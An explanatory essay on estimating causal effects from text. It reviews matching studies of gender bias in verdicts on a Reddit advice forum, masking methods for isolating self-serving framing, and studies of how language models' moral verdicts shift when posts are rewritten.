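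### How the researchers built the pairs

The researchers first estimated a propensity score for each post. A propensity score is the probability that a case receives the treatment, given its other recorded features. Here the treatment is a male narrator, so the score is the probability that a man wrote the post, judging by the story. The researchers deleted the age and gender tags and trained BERT to estimate this probability from the title and text. Two posts that score 30% are equally typical of male narrators, whoever wrote them. A score close to 0 or 100% suggests a situation that hardly anyone of the other gender reports.

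The first version of this model relied on words such as "wife" and "husband" to infer the narrator's gender. A preprint of the study gives the example of a narrator who did not want to attend an estranged father's funeral, although "my wife" thought it would be right to go. The model put the probability of a male narrator at 96%. When the researchers changed "wife" to "husband", it fell to 5%. The two versions describe the same quarrel and would make an almost perfect pair, but their scores were too far apart for them to be matched.

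The researchers therefore retrained the model on posts in which a program randomly swapped the gendered words half of the time. The new model gave the funeral post 26% with the original words and 25% with the swapped ones. A post about a pregnancy stayed at 2% or 3%, as it should, because the situation itself indicates a woman.

Posts with similar propensity scores can tell different stories. A quarrel about a funeral and one about a parking space could both have a score of 26%. The researchers therefore used a second program, SBERT, to turn each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. They measured the distance between two posts as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. A distance of 0 means the embeddings point in the same direction.

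A man's post and a woman's post could form a pair only if they met four conditions:

- The embedding distance was below a maximum, which the researchers varied from 0.15 to 0.35.
- The propensity scores differed by less than a fixed limit, known as a caliper.
- The narrators' ages were no more than five years apart.
- A topic model, which sorts texts by the words that tend to occur together, had put both posts under the same heading, such as "Family" or "Work and money".

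An algorithm then chose the pairs with the smallest total distance, using each post at most once.

The caliper is commonly set to a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores' log-odds. The published formula also divides the variance by the number of posts, which, read literally, makes the caliper about 130 times narrower. This may be a misprint. If the researchers did use the formula as printed, it would help explain why so few posts were matched.

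### The effect among matched posts

The quantity Betti and colleagues estimate is the average effect among the men's posts that found a match:

(1/N) × Σ (Y<sub>i</sub>(M) − Y<sub>i</sub>(F))

N is the number of pairs. Y<sub>i</sub>(M) is 1 if judges blamed the man in pair i and 0 if they did not, and Y<sub>i</sub>(F) is defined the same way for the woman. A pair adds 1 if judges blamed only the man, subtracts 1 if they blamed only the woman, and otherwise adds nothing.

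With a maximum distance of 0.25, the method produced 699 pairs and an effect of 0.06, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.10. Pairs in which judges blamed only the man outnumbered pairs in which they blamed only the woman by about 42. The odds ratio fell from 2.21 to 1.52. These figures imply that judges blamed roughly 21% of the matched men and 15% of the matched women. Judges blamed the matched men much less often than men on the forum as a whole, which fits the idea that many of the unmatched men told worse stories.

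The effect was small and not statistically significant at tighter distance limits. That is weak evidence that it disappears, because limits below 0.20 left fewer than 120 pairs, too few to detect an effect smaller than about 0.10. Across the 699 pairs, most of the effect came from the topic "Friendship and relationship". The "Family" pairs showed no significant effect, although they were the most numerous.

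The 699 pairs contain only about 6% of the men's posts. Betti and colleagues state that the estimate applies only to stories that both men and women tell, not to the whole forum. For the other 94%, the method found no sufficiently similar post by a woman, so it can't show how judges would have treated a woman who told the same story. These posts fail the overlap condition, which requires comparable cases both with and without the treatment.

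### What human readers made of the pairs

Researchers normally check a matched sample by comparing the averages and spread of its recorded features in the two groups. The propensity scores passed this check. But Keith and colleagues point out that texts have an advantage over most other data because people can read the matched pairs, and warn against adjusting for whole texts without doing so.

Five people who knew the forum well rated a random sample of 100 pairs, scoring the similarity of the two situations from 1 to 5. Three of them rated each pair, and the researchers used the median rating. By this measure, 63 pairs were somewhat or very similar. The raters agreed only moderately, with a chance-corrected score of 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement.

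| Posts compared | Number | Men's blame rate minus women's | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All posts, before matching | 33,421 posts | about 0.14 | not given |
| All matched pairs | 699 pairs | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Sampled pairs that readers found similar | 63 pairs | 0.03 | −0.10 to 0.16 |
| The other sampled pairs | 37 pairs | 0.30 | 0.14 to 0.46 |

Betti and colleagues conclude that the remaining effect comes from bad matches and that the forum's judges show no gender bias. The difference of 0.27 between the last two rows supports the first claim, since chance would not easily produce a difference that large. The second claim is less secure, because the interval for similar pairs includes the raw gap of 0.14 as well as zero. An effect of 0.03 corresponds to just two of the 63 pairs, and researchers would need roughly 2,500 good pairs to detect a true effect of that size reliably.

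The sample also looks somewhat unrepresentative. If 63% of all the pairs had an effect of 0.03 and the rest had an effect of 0.30, the overall effect would be 0.13, about twice the 0.06 that the researchers found. The discrepancy is within sampling error, but it shows that a sample of 100 pairs gives only a rough estimate of either figure.

Among the pairs that passed the distance limit, embedding distance was a poor guide to the readers' similarity ratings, so keeping only the closest pairs would not reliably remove bad matches. The rank correlation was a non-significant −0.10, where −1 would mean that greater distance always went with lower similarity. The correlation may be weak partly because the limit had already excluded more distant pairs.

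In one of the preprint's examples, all three readers found two posts about mothers and money very similar. In the first, a 17-year-old boy refuses to give his unemployed mother a small sum because she already owes him far more and often spends money on cigarettes. In the second, an 18-year-old woman with a minimum-wage job refuses to lend her mother $100 so that a relative can pay for luggage and fly in for Thanksgiving. The posts match well, but the boy offered to buy groceries instead, which some judges would count in his favour, and the woman's refusal might affect a relative's holiday.

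In a worse pair, one story was about a woman whose friend blocked her during an emotional conversation, and the other was about a man who had dropped his best friend over a joke about his dead mother. Both are about friends who fall out, which an embedding apparently weights heavily, but it can miss who did what to whom. The readers had agreed to treat a story in which the narrator yells at a relative as different from one in which the relative yells at the narrator.

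### Who the judges are and whom the quarrel is with

The matching also assumes that the judges of each story are a random sample of the forum's judges. Reddit does not reveal who votes, so Betti and colleagues could not check this or test whether judges favour their own gender. The 2026 study by Hou and colleagues partly fills that gap by identifying the gender of some judges from their own posts. In its data, women wrote 80% of the comments on men's posts and 82% of those on women's, so the gender mix was nearly the same for both.

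Because most of the commenters are women, a preference for one's own gender works against men. A woman shares her gender with 82% of the commenters and a man with 20%, so the 3.2-point preference that Hou and colleagues found would by itself raise blame for men by about 2 points. That increase is compatible with the 0.03 that Betti and colleagues found in similar pairs, and their method could not have detected it. The two papers seem to contradict each other mainly because the title of the earlier one says there is no bias, when the study only failed to find any.

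Hou and colleagues have a clear advantage over matching because they can compare men and women who comment on the same post, and so judge identical facts in identical words. But differences in what male and female narrators write about can still confound the comparison. If men wrote more often about neglecting the housework, and women judged this more harshly than men did, female judges would be relatively hard on male narrators. They would seem to favor their own gender even if nobody paid attention to the narrator's gender. Controls for broad topics such as romance and family would not remove this effect.

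Age has a similar but smaller effect. Narrowing the ratio between the judge's and the narrator's ages by a factor of 1.5 made a judge about 1 point more likely to side with the narrator. At that average rate, a 26-year-old would be nearly 2 points less likely to side with a 52-year-old than with someone their own age. The effect was stronger among younger judges and not significant at age 38. Because the forum's users are mostly young, this may help explain why earlier research on Reddit found more blame for older narrators, whereas the experiments that Betti and colleagues cite found milder judgments of older wrongdoers.

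The matching also does not account for the other party's gender, a limitation Betti and colleagues acknowledge. Swapping "wife" and "husband" in training made it possible to match a man's quarrel with his wife to a woman's quarrel with her husband. The narrator's gender and the other party's gender both differ within such a pair, so the estimate combines their effects.

Experiments with language models suggest that this could matter. In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 11,270 forum posts in all four combinations of male and female narrator and other party, then asked four other models for verdicts. This comes close to the ideal experiment, except that the judges were models. Making the narrator a woman reduced the odds of blame by 9% to 52%, while making the other party a woman multiplied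 them by 2.7 to 9.2.

Most verdicts stayed the same despite those large odds ratios. Changing one person's gender altered 5% to 19% of verdicts, depending on the model. Some of these changes cancelled out, leaving a net shift in women's favour of only 1.7 to 5.2 percentage points. An effect this small would be very hard to detect in 63 matched pairs.

Sharma and colleagues also found that the other party's gender mattered more in relationship conflicts than in family conflicts. Among the matched posts, the apparent bias against men was likewise concentrated in posts about friendships and relationships and absent from those about families. Human judges may therefore have been reacting partly to the girlfriend in the man's story. This is a guess, since models may not share the forum's biases.

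Si, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect support in *Harsher on Male?*. They gave ten models 1,298 invented scenarios in which the narrator admits to behaving badly. In scenarios about couples, they changed the gender of both partners, and the models put the full blame on men about 23 percentage points more often than on women. In public disputes, where only the narrator's gender changed, the difference was about 6 points. The disputes were also about different subjects, so the partner's gender may explain only part of the contrast.

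### Stories as told

Both BERT and SBERT take the narrator's own words as input, so the pairs are matched directly on the narrators' accounts and only indirectly on what happened. This is appropriate for testing whether a gender tag sways judges, but it is a problem for testing whether men and women receive the same blame for the same conduct.

Suppose men and women oversleep and miss a promised airport run equally often, but 70% of the women and 30% of the men describe it in self-serving wording. With the blame rates from the worked example, 50% for self-serving accounts of a serious act and 80% for plain ones, judges would blame 59% of the women and 71% of the men. Matching would pair men and women who wrote "my alarm didn't wake me", and separately pair those who wrote "I slept through my alarm". Within each kind of pair, judges would blame men and women at the same rate. An analyst might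 report that differences in the situation explain the gap, although everyone did the same thing.

This possibility is close to the researchers' own account. To support the idea that men and women post different stories, Betti and colleagues cite earlier work on Reddit in which women more often described their experiences as events that happened to them. This pattern could reflect different experiences or different ways of telling similar ones. Their second explanation covers both, and matching on the text cannot separate them.

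The readers' ratings of agency have the same ambiguity. For each post, the readers rated on a five-point scale how much of the event the narrator had caused or initiated. Blamed narrators scored about 0.7 points higher than the others. In similar pairs, men and women scored about the same, while in the other pairs men scored about half a point higher. Betti and colleagues take this as a hint that men post about situations for which they are more responsible. But the readers saw only the narrators' accounts, and a narrator who plays down their own part may score lower for the same behaviour.

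Matching also cannot account for facts that narrators omit. The shortened airport story, which leaves out that the narrator was out until two in the morning, would closely match a post by someone who overslept after a quiet evening at home. Equal verdicts would then show that judges treat the two accounts alike, even though the narrators behaved differently.

### If self-serving framing were the treatment

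To measure the effect of spin on verdicts, an analyst would need pairs of posts with the same facts and different framing. This would require several changes to the method, starting with the causal diagram. A quarrel can't affect the narrator's gender, so in Betti's diagram the events are a mediator, a step through which gender may influence the verdict. Matching on the story blocks that route and leaves the direct effect of gender. With spin, the events are a confounder because they can affect both the framing and the verdict, so a bad match would bring back the confounding.

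In the worked example, spin reduces blame by 20 points on average, but the raw difference is zero. Suppose good pairs show the true effect and bad pairs show the raw difference. If 37% of the pairs were bad, as in the readers' sample, the estimate would shrink from 20 points to about 13.

The propensity model would cause more trouble. The researchers could delete "F26" and swap "wife" for "husband" while leaving most of the story intact, but removing the spin from "my alarm didn't wake me" would also remove the fact that the narrator overslept. A model given the full post would detect self-serving wording directly and produce scores near 0 or 100%, leaving few pairs within the caliper.

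Embedding distance would also select the wrong pairs. It depends on wording as well as content, whereas the analyst would want posts with similar content but different wording. The closest pairs might barely differ in spin, and pairs that differ strongly in spin might be far apart partly because they describe different events. Human readers would also need new instructions to recognize the same conduct despite differences in grammar and tone, and to ignore the slant when rating similarity.

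Researchers could instead match posts on facts rather than text. Coders could reduce each post to a neutral list of who promised, did and knew what, and an algorithm could pair posts with the same list. If judges knew only what the post told them, matching on a complete list of the stated facts would leave framing as the only path from the events to the verdict. This would also control for the narrator's guilt, which judges can perceive only through the facts and the wording. But a complete list would be difficult to make, and if coders missed an excuse such as the hospital visit, its effect would again be mistaken for an effect of framing.

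## Masking the wording: estimating its effect when the text also carries the facts

Coding every fact in a story by hand is slow, and coders miss things. A program can instead learn the facts from the text and adjust for them statistically. But the text also contains the treatment, often in the same words as the facts, as in "my alarm didn't wake me".

Researchers call problems of this kind "text as treatment". In *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, Wibisono and Wang (2026) explain that a whole text can't be the treatment because almost no exact wording recurs, which leaves nothing to compare the text with. Their example is an instructor who wants her course description to attract more students. She can make the description more direct or more concrete, but she can't describe a statistics course as a chemistry course. The analyst therefore has to decide which part of the text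 stays fixed, then study features of the rest. In a forum post, the fixed part is the moral content and the rest is the framing.

### Ignorability and overlap

Each story has two potential outcomes: the verdict it would receive in self-serving wording and the one it would receive in plain wording. The effect of spin is the average difference between these verdicts across stories. Each narrator wrote only one version, so the analyst has to estimate the missing verdict from other people's stories, which works only under certain conditions.

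Ignorability means that, among stories with the same facts, the narrator's choice of wording is unrelated to how judges would respond to either the self-serving or the plain version. It fails if the analyst has overlooked an excuse that self-serving narrators mention more often. Overlap here means that, for every set of facts, some narrators use self-serving wording and others use plain wording. Most of the men's posts in the matching study failed the overlap condition.

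T is 1 for self-serving wording and 0 for plain wording. Z stands for the facts, and Y(t) is 1 if judges would blame the narrator under wording t and 0 if they would not. E is an average, and the vertical bar means "given".

- Effect of spin: τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]
- Ignorability: E[Y(t) | T = t, Z] = E[Y(t) | Z]
- Overlap: 0 < Pr(T = 1 | Z) < 1

Both conditions hold in the spin world of the worked example. Self-serving wording has a probability of 0.7 for the serious act and 0.3 for the minor one, and comparing stories about the same act gives the correct effect of −20 points.

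These conditions would still be needed in an experiment that showed randomly chosen forum posts to new judges. Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026) point out in *The Confounder Trap* that such an experiment measures the combined effect of a property and whatever else tends to appear in documents that have it. In the worked example, the experiment would find no effect, because judges blame 38% of the narrators in each group.

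### How a detailed representation reveals the wording

A program doesn't observe Z directly, so it converts the text into a list of numbers, called a representation, and adjusts for that. The representation must retain every fact that affects the verdict and also satisfy overlap.

These requirements conflict, a problem Neubrander and colleagues call the confounder trap. A representation detailed enough to record that the narrator overslept will usually also capture how the narrator worded it. Stories with similar representations then have the same wording, so the analyst has no comparable stories that are worded differently.

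The paper gives a limit on how many cases remain. Let e be a story's propensity score, here the probability that its wording is self-serving, given its representation. Let R be the lowest error rate that any program could achieve when guessing the wording from the representation. For a single story, the best possible guess is wrong with probability e or 1 − e, whichever is smaller. If e lies between a and 1 − a, that probability is at least a. So if a share s of the stories lie in this range, R must be at least a × s, which gives

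share of stories with a ≤ e ≤ 1 − a is at most R / a.

With R = 0.01 and a = 0.1, at most 10% of the stories are usable. Nobody knows R exactly, but if a program guesses the wording of new stories with an error rate of 1%, R can't be higher than 0.01. If a spin detector is very accurate, an analyst who wants to adjust for the same representation will therefore have few usable stories.

An analyst who estimates the effect without overlap will get unstable or misleading results. One standard method weights each story by the inverse of the probability of its wording. A plain story with a score of 0.99 counts 100 times, so a few unusual stories can determine the result. Another method predicts each story's verdict under both wordings, but it has to extrapolate to plain stories unlike any in the data.

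### Deletion and replacement masking

Neubrander and colleagues propose removing the words that define the treatment before the program learns its representation of the text. In their example, the treatment is whether a review is positive or negative. They remove the verbs from "I loved this book!" and "I hated this movie!", so the program can still learn what the product is but can't use "loved" or "hated" to separate the reviews.

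Deletion masking removes the words. This preserves overlap if, once the facts are known, the remaining text gives no further clue to the treatment (T ⊥ W⁻ | Z, where W⁻ is the masked text). A masked story's score is then an average of the scores for the sets of facts it might describe, so it can't fall outside their range. In the worked example, the facts alone give scores of 30% and 70%, so every masked story would score between those values.

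The result shows only that overlap is preserved. If deleting the words also removed a relevant fact, the scores would still look acceptable, but the analyst would be comparing accounts of different conduct.

Deletion also removes context that language models use, so for these models the researchers replace each listed word with a blank, which keeps the word order. The independence condition may then fail, because the blanks can reveal the treatment. If every treated document contains one listed word and no other document does, a program can identify the treated documents by looking for a blank. Self-serving wording comes close to this case, since "had no choice but to" is a recognizable phrase and plain wording often has no phrase of its own to mask.

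To limit the problem, the researchers train the program on masked text but calculate the effect from the original text, which has no blanks. They also penalize scores below 0.1 or above 0.9 during training. Replacement masking has no guarantee as strong as the one for deletion. The paper shows that overlap worsens gradually as more information about the treatment leaks through, but an analyst can't measure the leak directly.

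### Why erasing all treatment information goes too far

Concept erasure, which edits a finished representation to remove a chosen concept, seems more thorough. One such method, LEACE, ensures that no weighted sum of the numbers in the edited representation can predict the concept.

However, the facts also predict the wording. In the worked example, spin is more common in the serious stories, so a program that erases every clue to the wording must also erase the difference between the acts. The analyst then has nothing to adjust for and is left with the raw comparison, which shows no effect.

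LEACE failed in this way in a simulation by Neubrander and colleagues. They generated artificial documents from 20 topics, set the true effect at 0.5 and repeated the analysis 1,000 times. The table gives the results for the weighting method. An extreme score is one below 0.1 or above 0.9.

| Adjustment | Average bias | Documents with extreme scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.110 | Not applicable |
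| Representation of the full text | 0.090 | 99.98% |
| Full text after LEACE | 0.110 | 0.02% |
| Text with treatment words deleted | 0.009 | 1.7% |

LEACE produced the best overlap but did no better than making no adjustment, so good overlap is not evidence that the facts were preserved. Masking also helped less with other estimators. When the researchers predicted outcomes instead of weighting documents, the bias was only 0.019 with the full text, compared with 0.009 after masking.

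They then tested replacement masking on real Amazon reviews of about 13,500 health and personal care products, with simulated outcomes. For a yes-or-no outcome with strong confounding, the raw comparison was off by an average of 23 percentage points and masking by 10. With weaker confounding, the errors were 15 and 3 points. With a competing method that used the full text, only about 2% of products fell in the usable range. That method's bias under strong confounding was 5 or 19 points, depending on how they handled extreme scores, and its estimates varied much more from run to run.

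Both simulations are easier for masking than forum posts would be. In the artificial documents, the treatment words never occur in any other topic. In the Amazon test, the researchers took the confounding facts from the text left after masking. Masking therefore could not delete a fact that mattered, but it would do so in a forum post if it deleted "my alarm didn't wake me."

In their real application, Neubrander and colleagues used 8,000 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to test whether hedged complaints are less likely than confident ones to get a timely response. The difference was −3.3 percentage points before masking and −0.6 after, with an interval from −3.5 to 2.3 for the masked estimate. They conclude that hedging has no effect, but the interval also includes the raw difference, so a small effect remains possible.

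### Intended and perceived wording

*Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (Pryzant, Card and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study of complaints to the same bureau, raises a different difficulty, which is that the property a writer intends may not be the one a reader perceives. The obvious experiment would instruct the writer, for instance to be polite, but readers respond to what they perceive. Pryzant and colleagues prove that the effect of the intended property equals the effect of the perceived one if the text contains all the confounding information, overlap holds, and readers perceive exactly what the writer intended.

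The last assumption is reasonable for politeness, which usually works because the reader notices it, but spin may work best when it goes unnoticed. A narrator who sincerely remembers that the alarm failed may intend no spin, while a suspicious judge sees an excuse. An analyst can avoid some of this mismatch by defining the treatment as the presence of a particular phrase, regardless of motive. The estimate would then average over judges who recognized the phrase as spin and judges who did not.

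A program or word list usually has to label the wording, and it will make mistakes. Pryzant and colleagues show how these mistakes affect the estimate. Suppose 10% of the stories labelled self-serving are really plain, and 10% of those labelled plain are really self-serving. With proper adjustment for the facts, the estimated effect is the true effect multiplied by 1 − 0.1 − 0.1, so a true effect of 20 points is estimated as 16. This error is fairly harmless because it shrinks the effect without reversing it. But the result assumes that self-serving wording shifts judgments in the same direction in every story. If it helps some narrators and hurts others, and the program mislabels one group more often, the estimate can even have the wrong sign.

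Their method, TextCause, first trains a classifier to find treated texts that the word list missed. It then trains a language model to predict the outcome with and without the treatment, using the text to adjust for confounding. In tests on music reviews with simulated clicks, its estimates were off by an average of 0.4 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for the unadjusted comparison. It did worse in a scenario where confounding reversed the apparent effect. The true effect was −15 points, and TextCause estimated +0.5, which was still closer than the +6 from adjusting for product type alone.

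TextCause also performed poorly in the Amazon simulation by Neubrander and colleagues, where its errors for yes-or-no outcomes were about as large as those of the raw comparison. They attribute this to its training, which does not reward keeping information that predicts the treatment. The difference from the music review results may also be partly due to the data. In the music reviews, TextCause received the main confounder, whether the product was a CD, as a separate variable, while in the later simulation it had to find the confounders in the text. Forum posts are more like the later simulation because their moral content is not recorded as a separate variable.

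On the real complaints, politeness appeared to raise the chance of a timely response by 3 percentage points in the raw comparison and by 10 with TextCause. Without an experiment on the same complaints, it is hard to know which figure is closer to the truth.

### Selecting words or generating new texts

*Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (Zhang and Cai, 2025) describes a program that selects which words to keep, whereas masking starts with the words to remove. The program gives each word a weight and learns to rely on as few words as possible. It then checks for missing information by predicting the treatment and the outcome from the selected words. If the errors in these predictions are related, the selection has probably missed something, though unrelated errors don't prove that it is complete.

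A test of this method used hospital notes about patients with sepsis, with simulated treatments and outcomes. Compared with a language model that used the whole note, selection reduced the share of extreme scores from 31% to 11% and roughly halved the bias of the weighting method. A third method had extreme scores for only 1.5% of patients but more bias than selection, which again shows that overlap isn't a measure of accuracy.

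This approach is poorly suited to forum posts. In these tests, the text supplied only the confounding facts, not the treatment. If the treatment were self-serving wording, a program that selects words predicting both treatment and outcome might well select that wording. The moral content of a quarrel is also usually spread over the whole post. When Zhang and Cai spread the confounding information over the entire note, selection raised the weighting method's bias from 0.13 to 0.29.

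Researchers can also generate texts that differ in the treatment. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) do this by steering a language model. They break the model's internal activity into many features, choose one that seems to match a concept such as insults, and strengthen it while the model writes. They produced 607,500 texts this way from political advertisements, Reddit comments and remarks at city council meetings.

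Steering can change more than the intended feature. In one of their examples, the model replies to a resident who wants a ban on leaf blowers. Without extra steering towards insults, the reply supports the ban. With moderate steering it politely opposes the ban, and with stronger steering it insults the resident. The position has changed along with the tone, which in a moral story would amount to changing the facts. (These texts are also new replies, not rewordings of the original remark, although the researchers note that a model could be asked to rephrase.)

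Feldman and colleagues expect such side effects and try to adjust for them. Because the full representation predicts the treatment almost perfectly, they subtract from each of its numbers the part that the treatment predicts, and adjust for the remainder. This risks the same mistake as LEACE, because if steered texts differ in content on average, the subtraction removes that difference too. They prove that the remaining bias is limited if the texts being compared still have similar content and readers respond only gradually to differences in it. In their simulation, this method had much less error than adjusting for the full representation, but they generated the outcomes from the numbers left after the subtraction, so the simulation couldn't show what happens when the subtraction discards something that readers care about.

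### Masking a forum post by hand

Suppose the woman who told her brother to move out posts this invented account:

> My brother has lived in my flat since March and has never paid rent. He plays music while I sleep off my night shifts. Last week I had no choice but to tell him to leave by the end of the month. He says he has nowhere to go. AITA?

"Had no choice but to" is easy to mask. Without it, the sentence still reports that she told him to leave and gave him a deadline. One small problem is that deletion leaves "I tell him" where a plain account would have "I told him", so a program could use the verb form to detect the missing phrase. Reducing all verbs to their base form would fix this.

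Other kinds of framing are harder to mask.

| Self-serving choice | What masking would have to remove | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| "Had no choice but to" | The phrase | Small traces in the grammar |
| "My alarm didn't wake me" (airport story) | The clause | The fact that the narrator overslept disappears |
| Putting the unpaid rent and the music first | The order of the sentences | The order may also show who provoked whom |
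| Leaving out the brother's offer to pay rent | Nothing, because the offer isn't in the text | The offer stays missing |

An analyst could mask the order of sentences by representing the text only as word counts. But the analyst then couldn't distinguish "he shouted and I threw him out" from a story in which the shouting came afterwards.

The selection of facts is the hardest case. The narrator may have mentioned the music only because it helps her, but it is a real grievance that judges are right to count, so masking it would remove moral content.

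For treatments without a word list, Neubrander and colleagues suggest using only the penalty on extreme scores. In the Amazon test with strong confounding and a yes-or-no outcome, this left a bias of 14 points, compared with 10 for masking and 23 for the raw comparison. But this method has no theoretical guarantee, and the penalty can suppress any information that predicts the wording, including facts.

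### From masked stories to fairer verdicts

These studies applied their methods to product reviews, consumer complaints, clinical notes and political texts, but not to moral verdicts. Hou and colleagues' 2026 overview of research on the forum lists the matching study by Betti and colleagues but mentions no study that masks the wording or estimates its effect from existing posts.

Training a value learner on masked stories would not by itself correct for the spin, because the judges who supplied the verdicts saw it. The learner would do no better than the act-only learner in the worked example, which predicts 59% blame for the serious act instead of 80%.

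The full masking method could do better because it predicts the verdict from the masked story and a separate wording label, which a developer could set to "plain" for every story. If the masked text preserved all the relevant facts, the prediction for the serious act would match the fair-wording target of 80%.

Masked text could also help distinguish the spin world from the mitigation world, where self-serving stories often contain a real excuse that the analyst did not code. The excuse would remain in the masked text. Among the 750 stories without it, judges blame plain and self-serving narrators equally often for the same act, so the method should find that the wording has no effect. The other 250 stories all contain the excuse and are all self-serving, so they have no plain counterparts, and masking can't create any. A penalty that pushed their scores below 0.9 would only hide this lack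 of comparable stories.

In a manageable first study, researchers could use existing posts to estimate the effect of a few phrases, such as "had no choice but to". They could then remove those phrases from a sample of the posts and ask new judges for verdicts. If the estimate and the experimental result differed by more than chance would explain, the masked text had probably lost relevant facts or kept traces of the wording.

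## Rewriting stories with a language model

Deleting phrases removes spin only when specific phrases carry it. Changing a story's grammar, emphasis or point of view requires rewriting it, and language models make this practical for thousands of posts. The rewrite serves as the version the narrator might have written with a different framing. A difference in verdicts between the two versions then measures the effect of framing, provided that the model did not change the moral content and the judges answered the same question about both.

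### Eleven versions of each post

In March 2026, Tom van Nuenen and Pratik Sachdeva reported a large test of this kind in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote 2,939 forum posts in eleven ways, and GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B judged the originals and the rewrites. These models date from late 2024 and early 2025, so they are several generations old now.

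The table shows each kind of rewrite applied to the airport story. The examples are invented, but the flip rates come from the study. A flip means that a model's verdict on the rewrite differs from its most common verdict in three runs on the original.

| Kind of rewrite | Change to the airport story | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Surface: remove a sentence | The price of the ticket disappears | 7.9% |
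| Surface: change a trivial detail | Five in the morning becomes half past five | 6.9% |
| Surface: add a trivial detail | "It was a warm morning." | 8.1% |
| Persuasion: narrator expresses guilt | "I feel like I messed up here." | 10.5% |
| Persuasion: others blame the narrator | "Most people I talked to say I was wrong." | 11.6% |
| Persuasion: narrator admits a habit | "This isn't the first time I've overslept." | 12.1% |
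| Persuasion: narrator claims innocence | "I don't think I did anything wrong here." | 11.0% |
| Persuasion: others support the narrator | "My friends agree I wasn't wrong." | 9.1% |
| Persuasion: other party has a habit | "She always expects me to pay." | 10.6% |
| Point of view: first person, no forum language | "AITA?" becomes "Am I at fault?" | 21.3% |
| Point of view: third person | "The main person told their sister..." | 27.3% |

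Flip rates averaged 7.5% for surface edits, 10.8% for persuasion and 24.3% for point of view. Every model was most sensitive to point of view, with rates from 17.2% for GPT-4.1 to 30.2% for Qwen2.5.

Models also change their verdicts when the text stays the same. Across three runs on each original post, GPT-4.1 gave differing verdicts for 3.9% of posts and DeepSeek V3 for 13.4%, and the average across models was 8.3%. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat these figures as a noise floor and conclude that surface edits have no more effect than chance.

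That floor is somewhat too high. It counts a post if any of three runs disagrees, whereas a flip means that one new run differs from the most common verdict. If a model wavers between two verdicts and picks the rarer one with probability p, three runs disagree with probability 3p(1 − p). A fourth run on the same text differs from the majority with probability p(1 − p)(1 + 4p(1 − p)), which is between one third and two thirds as high. A floor of 8.3% therefore corresponds to chance flips of about 3% to 6%, so surface edits probably do have a small effect. Some of these edits may justifiably change the verdict. In one example, the program removed the narrator's height, age and weight from a post about body image, and at least three of the four models changed their verdict.

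### A new question along with the new story

The point-of-view rate is far above chance on either calculation, but it doesn't measure point of view alone. The prompts in the paper's appendix differ between versions, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva state that the models judged every version under identical instructions. For an original post, the prompt named the forum and asked for YTA, NTA or another of its codes. For the first-person rewrites, it asked the model to analyse an "ethical dilemma" and offered labels such as "At_Fault" and "No_One_At_Fault". For the third-person rewrites, it used a third set of labels, about "the main person". The 24.3% therefore combines the effects of a new text, a new prompt and new labels.

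The prompt and labels seem to account for much of the change in verdicts. Forum posts are already in the first person, so the first-person rewrites mainly removed the forum's language, yet they flipped 21.3% of verdicts. Moving the story into the third person raised that share by only six percentage points.

The labels could plausibly have this effect, because an NTA may mean only that the narrator did nothing terrible, as in the salesperson story, and a model may have learned to use the code this way. A label that includes the words "other parties are to blame" could push such cases towards "no one at fault". The verdicts did move in that direction, with fewer blaming one side alone and more blaming everyone or no one.

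In a separate experiment, the models' verdicts were sensitive to the format of the task. When the models had to give their explanation first, 22.8% of their verdicts on 100 unmodified posts changed. Moving the instructions to the system message, a separate field for standing instructions, changed 22.5%. When the models received only the story and could answer freely, 55.0% of the verdicts changed, and the share that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%.

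Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the format matters more than any rewrite, but the two sets of rates come from different mixtures of stories. The format experiment used equal numbers of posts for each of the four main verdicts. In the full collection, 55.6% of verdicts blamed the other party alone. Changing the format altered 40.5% of these verdicts at least once, compared with about 80% of the others. The overall rate is 71% if the four verdicts are weighted equally and about 58% if they are weighted by their frequency in the full collection, so the balanced sample inflates the rates by roughly a fifth. With that correction, asking for the explanation first would flip about 19% of verdicts, which is less than the point-of-view rewrites did. Free answers would still cause the most changes, although some of those changes are classification errors. The program that sorted the answers found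 no verdict in 40% of a test sample, while human readers found none in 15% to 19%.

Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, avoided the problem of labels when they tested newer models. They rewrote 200 posts as accounts about "Person A", let the models answer both versions freely, and had another model compare how much each answer blamed the narrator. A pair scored 1 if the answer to the first-person version was milder, 0 if it was harsher and 0.5 if both blamed the narrator equally. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged between 0.47 and 0.50, so they did not favour the narrator overall. Llama 4 Scout, an older model, averaged 0.56.

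Verdicts can change in opposite directions and still average near 0.5. The interval for Claude Sonnet 5 is 0.45 to 0.50. If it was calculated with the 200 posts as independent, its width implies that between 10% and 20% of the pairs differed. The older models look similar. When the point of view changed, about 13% of their judgments switched between blaming and clearing the narrator, and the remaining flips were only between verdicts such as NTA and NAH. The posts and definitions differ too much for a strict comparison, but the figures show no sign that newer models are much steadier.

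Even comparing two free-form answers requires judgment. In one case, a student wanted a friend to pay for a phone that broke when the friend tackled the student for a ball. The answer to the first-person version was that the narrator was wrong, while the answer to the third-person version was that the narrator had not acted "wrongly in a moral sense" but should not expect payment. Isley and colleagues counted these answers as the same but acknowledge that a reader could disagree.

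### Whether the rewrites kept the facts

Two reviewers checked 100 of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's rewrites, and both found that every one preserved the core conflict. They passed 99% and 95% of the rewrites overall. However, one reviewer noticed unintended changes in 19 rewrites and the other in 8, and they disagreed about 25. So at least one reviewer flagged 26 rewrites for unintended changes, but both flagged only one of them.

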